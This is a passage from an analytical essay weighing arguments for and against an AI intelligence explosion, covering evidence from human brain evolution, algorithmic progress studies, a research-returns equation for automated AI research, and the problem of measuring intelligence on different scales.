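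Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect an explosion. The first is that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic methods. Agriculture, science and computers all came from much the same brain. An AI could improve its equivalents of these things, which Intel's engineers could not do with their brains, so its growth should be faster than ours. This is a good reason to expect more research effort, but it doesn't show that each gain would be easy. His second reason, which draws on evolution, is meant to show that.

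### From chimpanzees to people

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, and only the human line has since developed science and technology. In that time the human brain has grown to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, apparently with few changes to its basic design. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Why AI may not foom*, says the human brain is three times the size expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for planning, is six times the expected size.

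Yudkowsky infers that natural selection, with constant pressure and no insight, did not run into diminishing returns in improving brains, at least up to the human level. He also notes that going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement were far harder than the last. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

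The figures show that at least one very large qualitative gain was within reach. No practical number of chimpanzees could build a nuclear reactor, yet evolution, an undirected process, produced a brain that could, with three or four times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's. Size alone can't explain this gain, since AI developers have tripled the size of their models many times and no single tripling has produced a comparable jump.

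We can't infer from the figures how much work an engineer would need to do to achieve a similar gain. Six million years at twenty years per generation is 300,000 generations, and each was a trial of a whole population of brains over entire lifetimes. No company could run that many full trials. An engineer who understood the problem would need far fewer, but nobody knows how many.

The gap in technology also greatly exaggerates the gap between the brains. As *Why AI may not foom* points out, hunter-gatherers' designs were not a thousand times better than chimpanzees', and much of what modern people can do comes from education. People lacked science for most of the time they have had modern brains. The post adds that human brains may have benefited from several things at once, including denser neurons, more connections and the extra calories from cooking. If so, human evolution is poor evidence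 about improving software alone.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that symbolic language and cumulative culture made the difference between chimps and humans, and that the step from having none to having some can happen only once. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* compares evolution to a strange training scheme in which every animal starts from nothing, learns for a lifetime and is then deleted. Abilities would inevitably jump once learners in that scheme could build on what earlier learners knew. People don't train AI this way, and language models already learn from much of what humanity has written.

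I think this best explains why the gap in technology is so wide, but it doesn't explain why our ancestors could accumulate culture when chimpanzees could not. Some change to the brain presumably made that possible, and it may have been small.

### Was evolution trying?

In a 2018 blog post, Paul Christiano gave a different explanation, which Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, named the *Changing selection pressures argument* in 2020. Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favoured technological ability in them. Once it began to favour something close to that ability in human ancestors, such as learning from others, progress was fast.

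A breeder who has always chosen dogs for their coats and then starts choosing them for speed will soon get much faster dogs, but only because nobody had yet made the easy improvements. The jump to human intelligence could likewise have come from easy improvements, with later gains being harder. AI developers, by contrast, always try to make their systems useful. Christiano concludes, in a passage quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that progress in usefulness "is much more likely to be linear".

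Yudkowsky replies that natural selection never favoured people for their ability to build nuclear reactors either. It favoured making hand axes and outwitting other people, and the resulting brain was also good enough for physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added many in the time available. So a small change to a brain can bring ability in many fields at once, whatever the change was originally for. In his view, an AI designer could come across a change like that too.

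Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two claims: that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along, and that AI developers will keep selecting for whatever makes their systems more capable. To test the first, he asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought such changes obviously existed, since humans had evolved. If the commenter is right, the disagreement is about whether developers would overlook a similarly simple change for long. If they don't, they will adopt such changes one at a time, and progress will look smooth.

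Christiano's reply is a stronger argument against a sudden jump in intelligence than against the claim that large gains are easy. Even if steady selection had smoothly turned something like a chimpanzee into something like a person, the changes needed might still have been small in total. A large and fast AI workforce could make changes of that size within months, even if progress were smooth.

### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

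Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks AI developers have overlooked such a change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. He expects somebody to discover it eventually and doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence without it.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units that each have roughly six layers. The design has to be simple enough to fit into the human genome. People have learned to farm, do science and run large companies with that one design, without needing a new one for each job. Byrnes expects an AI of this kind to learn new jobs as a person does, so developers wouldn't need a separate research project for each one.

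He expects very little work to separate the first impressive version from superintelligence:

| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Research needed | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time needed | 0 to 2 years |
| Computing power for human-level AI | About one gaming graphics card, even for training |

By comparison, he says, the scenario *AI 2027* involves millions of person-years of research to cover the same range of ability. In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects resistance to be so low that the jump needs no increase in effort. Byrnes thinks it would happen even without recursive self-improvement, which could only shorten it further.

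Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. Once a brain-like AI reached human level, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. But in a board game the rules determine who has won, so the program can check its progress millions of times a day, while much research has no such check.

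A critic might reply that developers would use all these advantages earlier, to make up for the weaknesses of a less capable system, and that progress would therefore be gradual. Byrnes answers that this would require a problem that holds the system back and takes years to fix, but doesn't stop the system from being impressive, and he can't think of one. Language models are arguably an example, since they have been impressive for years while developers worked through their weaknesses. Byrnes's explanation is that they learn mainly by imitating human text, which brings them quickly to what people already know but makes it unclear how to go further.

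I don't think Byrnes's argument from the genome works as well as he suggests. It shows that the design is short, but short things can be hard to find. A ten-digit code fits on a scrap of paper and can still take ten billion guesses. Byrnes accepts that the core may be very hard to discover, and notes that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't been enough. He claims that everything after the discovery would be easy, but the length of the design is weak evidence for that.

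### How language models improved

The usual reply to Byrnes is that AI has progressed through many separate improvements and much more computing power, with no single secret. Developers do need less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) cites three estimates, which imply that the amount halves every six to eight months.

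The idea that algorithmic progress came from many small improvements has recently become harder to defend. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the key innovations in small experiments and found that together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other research, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than a hundredfold, so a factor of more than 220 remained to be explained.

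The researchers traced most of it to innovations that save more as models get larger. Such a method might save half the computing power in a small model and nine-tenths in a large one, so a small experiment would miss most of its value. According to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from their group at MIT, much of what looks like progress in algorithms may therefore come from greater computing power. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose most important innovations work best at large scale. Its final training run needed about 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

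These findings support both sides. A few ideas mattered much more than the rest, as Byrnes would expect, but their value depended on a huge increase in computing power, which he thinks a brain-like AI wouldn't need. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that the long series of improvements reflects language models' reliance on data and computing power, so it is weak evidence about a different kind of AI. That defence is fair, but it also means that the recent history of AI can't count in his favour and that his case depends almost entirely on evidence from the brain.

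Efficiency figures can also miss qualitative gains. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes had set aside methods such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a model for correct solutions. The reader credits this method with enabling models to do advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for earlier models. If that is right, one fairly simple idea produced a large qualitative gain, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

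### What the evidence would look like if gains were hard

The sudden appearance of human technology is weak evidence that gains in intelligence are easy to come by. It could still have happened if better brains were very hard to find, because culture builds on itself once it starts. The people discussing it would also belong to a species that had succeeded, however many others had failed. The pace at which brains improved is better evidence, because if better brains were so hard to find, each improvement should have taken longer than the last under constant selection.

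But selection may not have been constant. In *New report*, his summary of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky takes the growth of the human brain as a sign that extra brain tissue was bringing increasing benefits for survival and reproduction, presumably because its wiring had improved. If so, selection for larger brains was getting stronger, and intelligence could have improved steadily even if further gains were becoming harder, as they did with computer chips.

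If the proportionality thesis were false, more intelligent designers would make smaller and smaller proportional improvements. The history of AI can't show whether they do, because until recently people designed every system, and people did not become much more intelligent. A test would need several generations of AI systems, each doing most of the research on the next with the same amount of computing power.

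If gains in language models were hard to come by, better algorithms would mostly stop appearing once computing power stopped growing. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues point somewhat in that direction, but computing power grew throughout the period they studied. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependent algorithms could support a plausible argument for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion, depending on the model's other assumptions.

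Byrnes's hypothesis is the hardest to check in advance. Researchers have failed for decades to find a simple core of intelligence, but we would expect that both if there were no such core and if there were one that was hard to find. We could tell the two apart only after somebody had a new method that began to work. If gains were hard, the method would be only slightly useful for years while researchers fixed one weakness after another. If Byrnes is right, it would go from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years at most, which would leave very little time to act on the result.

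## The case that a large workforce of AI researchers would bring rapid gains

Byrnes's forecast depends on a discovery that researchers have failed to make for decades. A third argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that AI systems merely come to match the people who now do AI research, and it doesn't require such a discovery. A company could then run an enormous number of these systems on chips it already owns. Whenever they found a way to make their own software more efficient, the same chips could run more of them, and the larger workforce would find the next improvement sooner.

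Hertling described part of this in 2014, but in his version better chips increased the number of copies. In the newer argument, the copies' own research increases it, so progress doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out this argument about automating research and development (R&D) in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan, Winter and colleagues restated it for policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Twenty-two people wrote the second paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson also contributed to it, so the two papers are not independent of each other.

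### From thousands of researchers to millions

For rapid gains, "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research," according to *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the online essay series *Situational Awareness*. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI can do completely. The work happens mostly on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies trying to automate it know it better than any other job. A better training method can also be used almost immediately, whereas a better chip usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

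Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second. The number rises as models get larger, and Forethought expects it to reach many millions within a few years. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues think a single leading developer already has enough computing power for a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

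That proviso may not hold at first. Current models give better answers when they use more computing power on each question, so the first system to match the best researchers might need a great deal of it to do so. In an example from Forethought, an AI needs thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one. Ten million such systems would do as much work as a few thousand people. The AI workforce would then start out roughly as large as the present human one, and nearly all of its growth would have to come from better software. At the recent pace of about one doubling every six months, a thousandfold expansion would take five years.

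The workforce may grow gradually rather than jump from thousands to millions as soon as AI first matches human researchers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 blog post, describes each leading company's effective workforce growing to tens of thousands within a year or two and then to hundreds of thousands. The main argument still holds if growth starts slowly, because it depends more on what happens after each improvement than on the initial number of copies.

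### The research equation

Recent models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of technology. The philosopher Toby Ord shows how it applies to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If A is software efficiency and L is the number of researchers, the equation is:

Rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ (delta) is a constant representing the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) represents the stepping-on-toes effect, in which researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and lose time to coordination. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but if λ is 0.5, they get only 1.41 times as much done.

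The exponent β (beta) represents the fishing-out effect, which Thorstad considers inescapable. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage falls as the field advances.

We can get from this equation to the condition for an explosion in four steps.

1. Divide both sides by A to get the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. If β is 0.5, growth halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled. Jones suggested that technology has kept growing exponentially only because the population has too.
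2. Replace the human researchers with AI. The number of copies a company can run depends on its computing power, C, and on how efficiently its software uses that power. So L = C × A.
3. Put C × A in place of L. The growth rate becomes δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).
4. Hold computing power fixed, so that only A^(λ−β) can change. If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes growth faster. If λ is smaller than β, every improvement makes growth slower, and if the two are equal, growth stays at the same rate.

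In this model, each software improvement adds researchers, which speeds up the search for further improvements, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, which slows the search. The first effect depends on λ and the second on β.

The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β, so they are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because when research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency grew by 30% a year while effort grew by 20%, r would be 1.5. Forethought uses historical growth rates in this way, and its best guess for r with a fixed stock of chips is between about 0.5 and 2, which spans the threshold of 1.

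Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β on A before the division in step 1. His r exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does, but the two values can otherwise differ widely, as in these made-up cases.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Ord's r = 1 + λ − β | Growth rate after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 41% faster |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 7% faster |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
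| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% slower |

In both of the first two rows, r is 2, but progress speeds up much more sharply in the first. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how sharply.

### More copies of the same mind

Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy model in which every doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. As in *Why AI may not foom*, the doublings speed up if each takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slow down if each takes more.

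In that post, however, each doubling made the AI twice as intelligent. In Forethought's model, the number of researchers doubles but their ability stays the same, so the argument doesn't need Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Forethought also accepts most of what Naam and Thorstad say about difficulty, since every doubling in the model takes more work than the one before, but it denies that the work must at least double each time.

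Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and AI has already cut the doubling time for efficiency to one month when it takes over the research. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but Forethought calculates that efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Most of that speed comes from the assumption that doublings start at one month, so the case for rapid gains depends partly on how much the first large expansion of the workforce would speed up progress.

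### How much would extra researchers add?

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, so a workforce many times larger should speed it up. The slowdown is plausible, but the speedup doesn't follow from it. A restaurant that lost nine of its ten cooks would serve far fewer meals, but hiring ninety more wouldn't let it serve ten times as many, because they would all need the same stoves. AI researchers similarly share a limited supply of chips for experiments.

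Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up is more cautious than its graphs. It guesses that the first large AI workforce might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to a month or two, a speed-up of three to six times. If the workforce grew a thousandfold, from thousands to millions, that speed-up would imply a λ of only about 0.2. This is only a rough check, because Forethought doesn't say how much the workforce would grow. Yet its graphs of what happens next leave out the stepping-on-toes effect, which amounts to setting λ at 1.

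That choice makes a large difference. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last when λ is 1, but only 9% less when λ is 0.2. Progress accelerates in both cases, but with the lower λ the doubling time halves only after about seven doublings, which is more than a hundredfold gain in efficiency. A low λ would therefore weaken the initial jump and slow the acceleration that follows.

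The same caution applies to the main forecast from Chan and colleagues. They predict that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. Halving both λ and β, with the same r and starting pace, would double the time needed for a tenfold increase.

The chips can make each copy faster as well as add more copies. In this equation, a researcher who works ten times as fast counts the same as ten researchers. In practice the fast one probably contributes more, because much research happens in steps that each depend on the last, and a single researcher doesn't have to coordinate with others. Forethought mentions a system that does a month's worth of thinking every day. If a developer can use efficiency gains to make AI researchers faster as well as more numerous, the effective λ should be higher than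 experience with large human teams suggests.

### How long the acceleration could last

If r stayed above 1 forever, the equation would give infinite efficiency on a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation would stop fitting at some point, but if efficiency had grown by many orders of magnitude by then, the equation could still be right about most of that growth. Ord also shows that efficiency can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date. This happens if each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the total number of researchers.

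Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to 0, since there is a limit to what software can achieve on a fixed set of chips. It gives two reasons to think this limit is well above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Human abilities vary widely, which suggests that the typical researcher is far below the maximum. And developers will probably train those first systems with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be a lot of waste to remove. These are good reasons to think that better software exists, but they don't show that r would stay above 1 on the way to it, because the remaining improvements could be large and still very hard to find.

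Training time is another constraint. A leading run can take three months or more, and extra researchers don't shorten it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time between AI generations rapidly approaches zero. Forethought replies that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful system. Developers could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider both options possible but say it is unclear how far developers could take them.

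### Data and the last human tasks

The equation also leaves out data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome these limits by using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

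AI research suits this method because an AI system can change training code, run it and measure the result. In biology, a check may take months of laboratory work. An explosion could therefore produce systems that are extremely good at AI research and programming well before they are equally good at medicine. But even in AI research, most quick checks are small experiments, so the workforce could miss the scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

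Step 2 of the derivation assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do some necessary part of it, that part becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that AI automates to different degrees. In the model, such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough, but the model doesn't show whether it will. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they would hold back progress.

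The basic model is too pessimistic in keeping computing power fixed, because AI companies keep buying more chips and AI could help design and make them. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* treats better chip technology and greater chip production as separate feedback loops, alongside the software loop. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the equation, C then rises as well as A. Growth can therefore speed up even if r is somewhat below 1, though only as fast as people and machines can build the hardware.

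Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence. I think their argument supports this modest claim. The growing difficulty of research doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because the workforce could grow faster than the difficulty. But for several of the frictions they report mixed evidence or no direct evidence, which is also consistent with a fizzle.

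### An explosion of efficiency

No matter how much A rises in the equation, no individual researcher becomes more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore objects that the equation "isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion at all". The model describes an explosion of efficiency, or more precisely of labour.

Ord still regards the model as "something of a lower bound" on an intelligence explosion. If a company can always fall back on adding copies, the option of making them more intelligent shouldn't leave it worse off.

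The predicted curve is a lower bound only if the model's assumptions about labour are correct. If a million copies mostly duplicated each other's work, or spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, real progress could fall below the curve. More intelligent researchers might avoid some of these problems, for example by choosing better experiments, but the model doesn't show that they would.

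A labour explosion could also lead to an intelligence explosion. A thousand chimpanzees would not produce a physicist's theory of the tides, but people of ordinary human intelligence have already made qualitative gains in AI. They designed every AI system until recently, including the first ones that could program or do advanced mathematics. A workforce equal to millions of such researchers should be able to find more of these gains, unless the remaining ones are far harder to find.

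Forethought tries to include gains in intelligence by converting them into copies. If a more capable system gets as much research done as two of the old ones, the paper counts that as one doubling of software. This works well for modest gains. For example, a system that wastes half as many experiments may be worth two of the old ones. But no practical number of copies can match a qualitative gain, so the equation leaves these gains out. If they are common, progress could be much faster than the equation predicts.

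The conversion also has a hidden drawback. Forethought notes that most historical figures for software efficiency measure the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. The feedback loop in the equation depends instead on reducing the computing power needed to run one. More efficient training doesn't directly add any researchers. A company can use the computing power it saves to train a larger model, but a larger model usually takes more computing power to run, so the same chips would support fewer copies. The company would benefit only if each copy's improvement at research more than made up for the smaller number of copies.

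## What one step up in intelligence costs and what it buys

Whether it is better to run fewer, more intelligent AI researchers depends on how many resources the extra intelligence takes and how much more research it produces. Naam and Chalmers both discussed this in terms of minds "twice as intelligent" or a hundred times as intelligent as others, but these phrases have no fixed meaning.

### The same progress on different scales

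*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* separates two problems in measuring intelligence. The first is that researchers disagree about what to measure. Most AI tests measure what a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On his view, a proper measure would divide what a system can do by the data and computing power it needed. The second problem, which gets less attention, is that even if everybody agreed on how to rank systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how much more intelligent one system was than another.

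Chess illustrates the second problem. A player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a simpler quantity, strength. A player with three times another's strength has three-to-one odds of beating them. Here is a made-up chess program that improves steadily for thirty years.

| Year | Elo rating | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,800 | 100 |
| 30 | 3,200 | 1,000 |

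The Elo column shows linear progress and the strength column shows exponential progress, although both describe the same program playing the same games.

Naam's exponent also depends on the scale. We could just as well measure his machines by the square of the number he used, or by its logarithm.

| Scale | First three machines | Ceiling | How difficulty grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's number | 2, 2.83, 3.36 | 4 | As the square of the score |
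| Its square | 4, 8, 11.3 | 16 | In proportion to the score |
| Its logarithm (base 2) | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 2 | Fourfold with each added point |

The second machine is 41% more intelligent than the first on Naam's scale and twice as intelligent on the next scale. Difficulty is linear on this next scale, which Naam thought might permit a takeoff, and exponential on the logarithmic scale, as in his follow-up post. Yet the machines level off on all three scales, because changing the scale also changes how design ability depends on intelligence. When difficulty is linear, a machine with four times the score has only twice the design ability. We therefore can't infer whether there will be a takeoff from an exponent for difficulty unless we also know how much better a higher-scoring machine is at designing its successor.

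Current measures of AI have the same problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts them with a thermometer, on which one extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI capability works like that. Lewis points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, giving a model more credit for doing well on benchmarks where other capable models score poorly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. On a similar index of mathematical ability, described in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), each added point multiplies the odds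 of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor, just as each added Elo point multiplies the odds of a win. If the score on such an index rises at a steady rate, those odds grow exponentially.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the lack of a clear measure of intelligence among the computer scientist Toby Walsh's reasons for doubting that an intelligence explosion is inevitable. This lack is at least as much of a problem for the claim that gains are hard, because whether each gain is smaller than the last also depends on the scale used.

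### Does intelligence have a maximum?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. He used a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over every environment it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. The score always falls between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. At face value, this upper limit rules out an intelligence explosion.

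Hutter explains the idea with games. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't improve, however fast its computer. Chess also has a perfect way to play, but finding it by searching every line to the end of the game would take far more computing power than anyone could have. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. AIXI is even further out of reach, because no computer could run it.

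Rescaling can also make a limit disappear. Suppose we replace a program's score s with 1/(1 − s). Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and a perfect score becomes infinite. Hutter finds the original scale more natural and doesn't think reaching a perfect score would be a real explosion. But he allows that a tiny advantage near the top could decide which of two agents survives.

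Some measures in use behave like this. Engineers often measure a machine by the average time it runs between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the research organisation METR has a somewhat similar measure for AI, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the system never fails at the kind of tasks METR tests. It could still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work.

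Hutter's result shows that a best possible agent exists, under his definition. It doesn't show how far below that agent we are, which matters much more here. Hutter can't rule out that people are already close to the top, but he doubts it and sees no good argument for it. He also thought an explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms, but he gave little argument for this. Forethought's software feedback loop would prove him wrong on this if it worked.

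### A test that works on any scale

Work and time do have units, so the claim that gains are hard is better stated in terms of them. Take a series of AI researchers, each better than the last by a fixed step on some test. We can then ask two things:

- How many times as much research does each step take as the step before?
- How many times as much research can the AI workforce do in a month after each step?

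Progress accelerates if the second number is larger and slows down if the first is.

Suppose each step takes ten times as much research as the last, and the first step takes a year. If each step also makes the workforce twelve times as productive, the first four steps take 12, 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months. If each step makes the workforce only six times as productive, they take 12, 20, 33 and 56 months. The research needed rises tenfold per step in both cases, so a steep rise alone doesn't show that progress will slow.

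These answers are the same whether the test uses Elo ratings, strength or any other measure that ranks the systems in the same order. The size of the steps matters a little more. Steps twice as long would each cost a hundred times more and make the first workforce 144 times as productive, so productivity would still increase by a larger factor than cost.

### What a step costs

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Their prediction error falls as a power of the amount of computation used in training, a pattern known as a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same percentage, not counting the part that no amount of training can remove. With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, ten times the computation cuts the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much computation.

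Prediction error is another scale with no fixed relation to ability, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that gains in intelligence are hard to come by. Most of a text is easy to predict, and a small fall in the average error can come from getting the few hard parts right. Test scores are more encouraging. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Scores on hard competition mathematics rose by about 17 points. Those results come from older models, and the trend couldn't have lasted long in any case. Guessing gets 25% on a test with four choices, so about six tenfold increases at 12 points each would take a model from there to the maximum.

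The ECI has no such maximum. Its best score has recently risen by roughly 15 points a year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) estimates that effective compute has grown about fifteenfold a year. Together, these rates imply about 13 ECI points for each tenfold gain in effective compute. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then correspond to a gain of about thirty- or fortyfold. The estimate of effective compute growth is rough, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

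We also can't assume that every tenfold gain brings the same improvement. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes only that capability is a smooth function of effective compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) asked whether the gains from training on more text had mostly run out, or whether developers had not yet taken large enough steps to tell, since OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was perhaps the only model with a solid tenfold gain over its predecessors.

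A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Each tenfold increase in thinking time improves the results by roughly the same amount. By rough estimates, it takes about 1,000 times as much thinking to match the benefit of 100 times as much training. Developers pay for training once but for thinking every time they use the model.

Longer thinking also stops helping at some point. On METR's software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o levelled off at tasks that take a person roughly ten minutes, however much text it could produce while working. The later GPT-5 managed tasks of more than two hours. No practical amount of thinking would have let GPT-4o do those longer tasks, so GPT-5 did more than lower the cost of doing them.

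Effective compute is a limited measure of what a gain in intelligence requires. It measures a better method by the extra computing power the old method would have needed to match it. If no practical amount would have been enough, the result is effectively infinite. Figures for what each tenfold gain requires are therefore least reliable for qualitative gains.

### How much better each researcher gets

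In Redwood Research's post, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that once AI matches the best human researchers, another tenfold gain in effective compute would bring three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. A person one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of the people in their field. In a field of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median.

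Greenblatt also gives a version in which each copy improves its rank twentyfold, as if it went from the 2,000th best person in the field to the 100th. Beyond the human range, he prefers to measure in standard deviations, because improvements in rank seem too small there. For example, the best Go programs would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths.

He calls the whole exercise speculative. His figure for quality draws on several comparisons that disagree.

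| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| The Go program AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 varies a lot between exams. It was half a standard deviation on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The brain estimate is based on the fact that people with 12% larger brains score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. About twenty increases of 12% would make a brain ten times as large, which gives six standard deviations. Greenblatt lowers this estimate for several reasons, including that the genes behind a larger brain may also improve it in other ways. He gives more weight to the record of AI, which seems right, since nobody has observed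 a human brain ten times the normal size.

A standard deviation measures a researcher's position among other people, so it doesn't measure how much more research they do. Exams are also a poor guide to research. Language models passed difficult exams years before they could do a researcher's job. We therefore need a second conversion, from ability to research output.

### What better judgement is worth

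The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built this conversion into a forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) splits AI research into coding and "research taste", which is judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from the results. An AI that automates coding lets a company run experiments faster, but the supply of chips soon limits how many it can run. Better taste helps even without more experiments, because the company gets more out of each one.

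In the model, a researcher better than 99.9% of their colleagues has 3.7 times the judgement of the median one. They are about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies judgement by about 1.5. The model extends this curve beyond the human range, up to a limit. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about fifty times the median researcher's judgement. The modellers checked the shape of the curve with a survey, but only twelve people answered it, and none of them could draw on experience of researchers beyond the human range.

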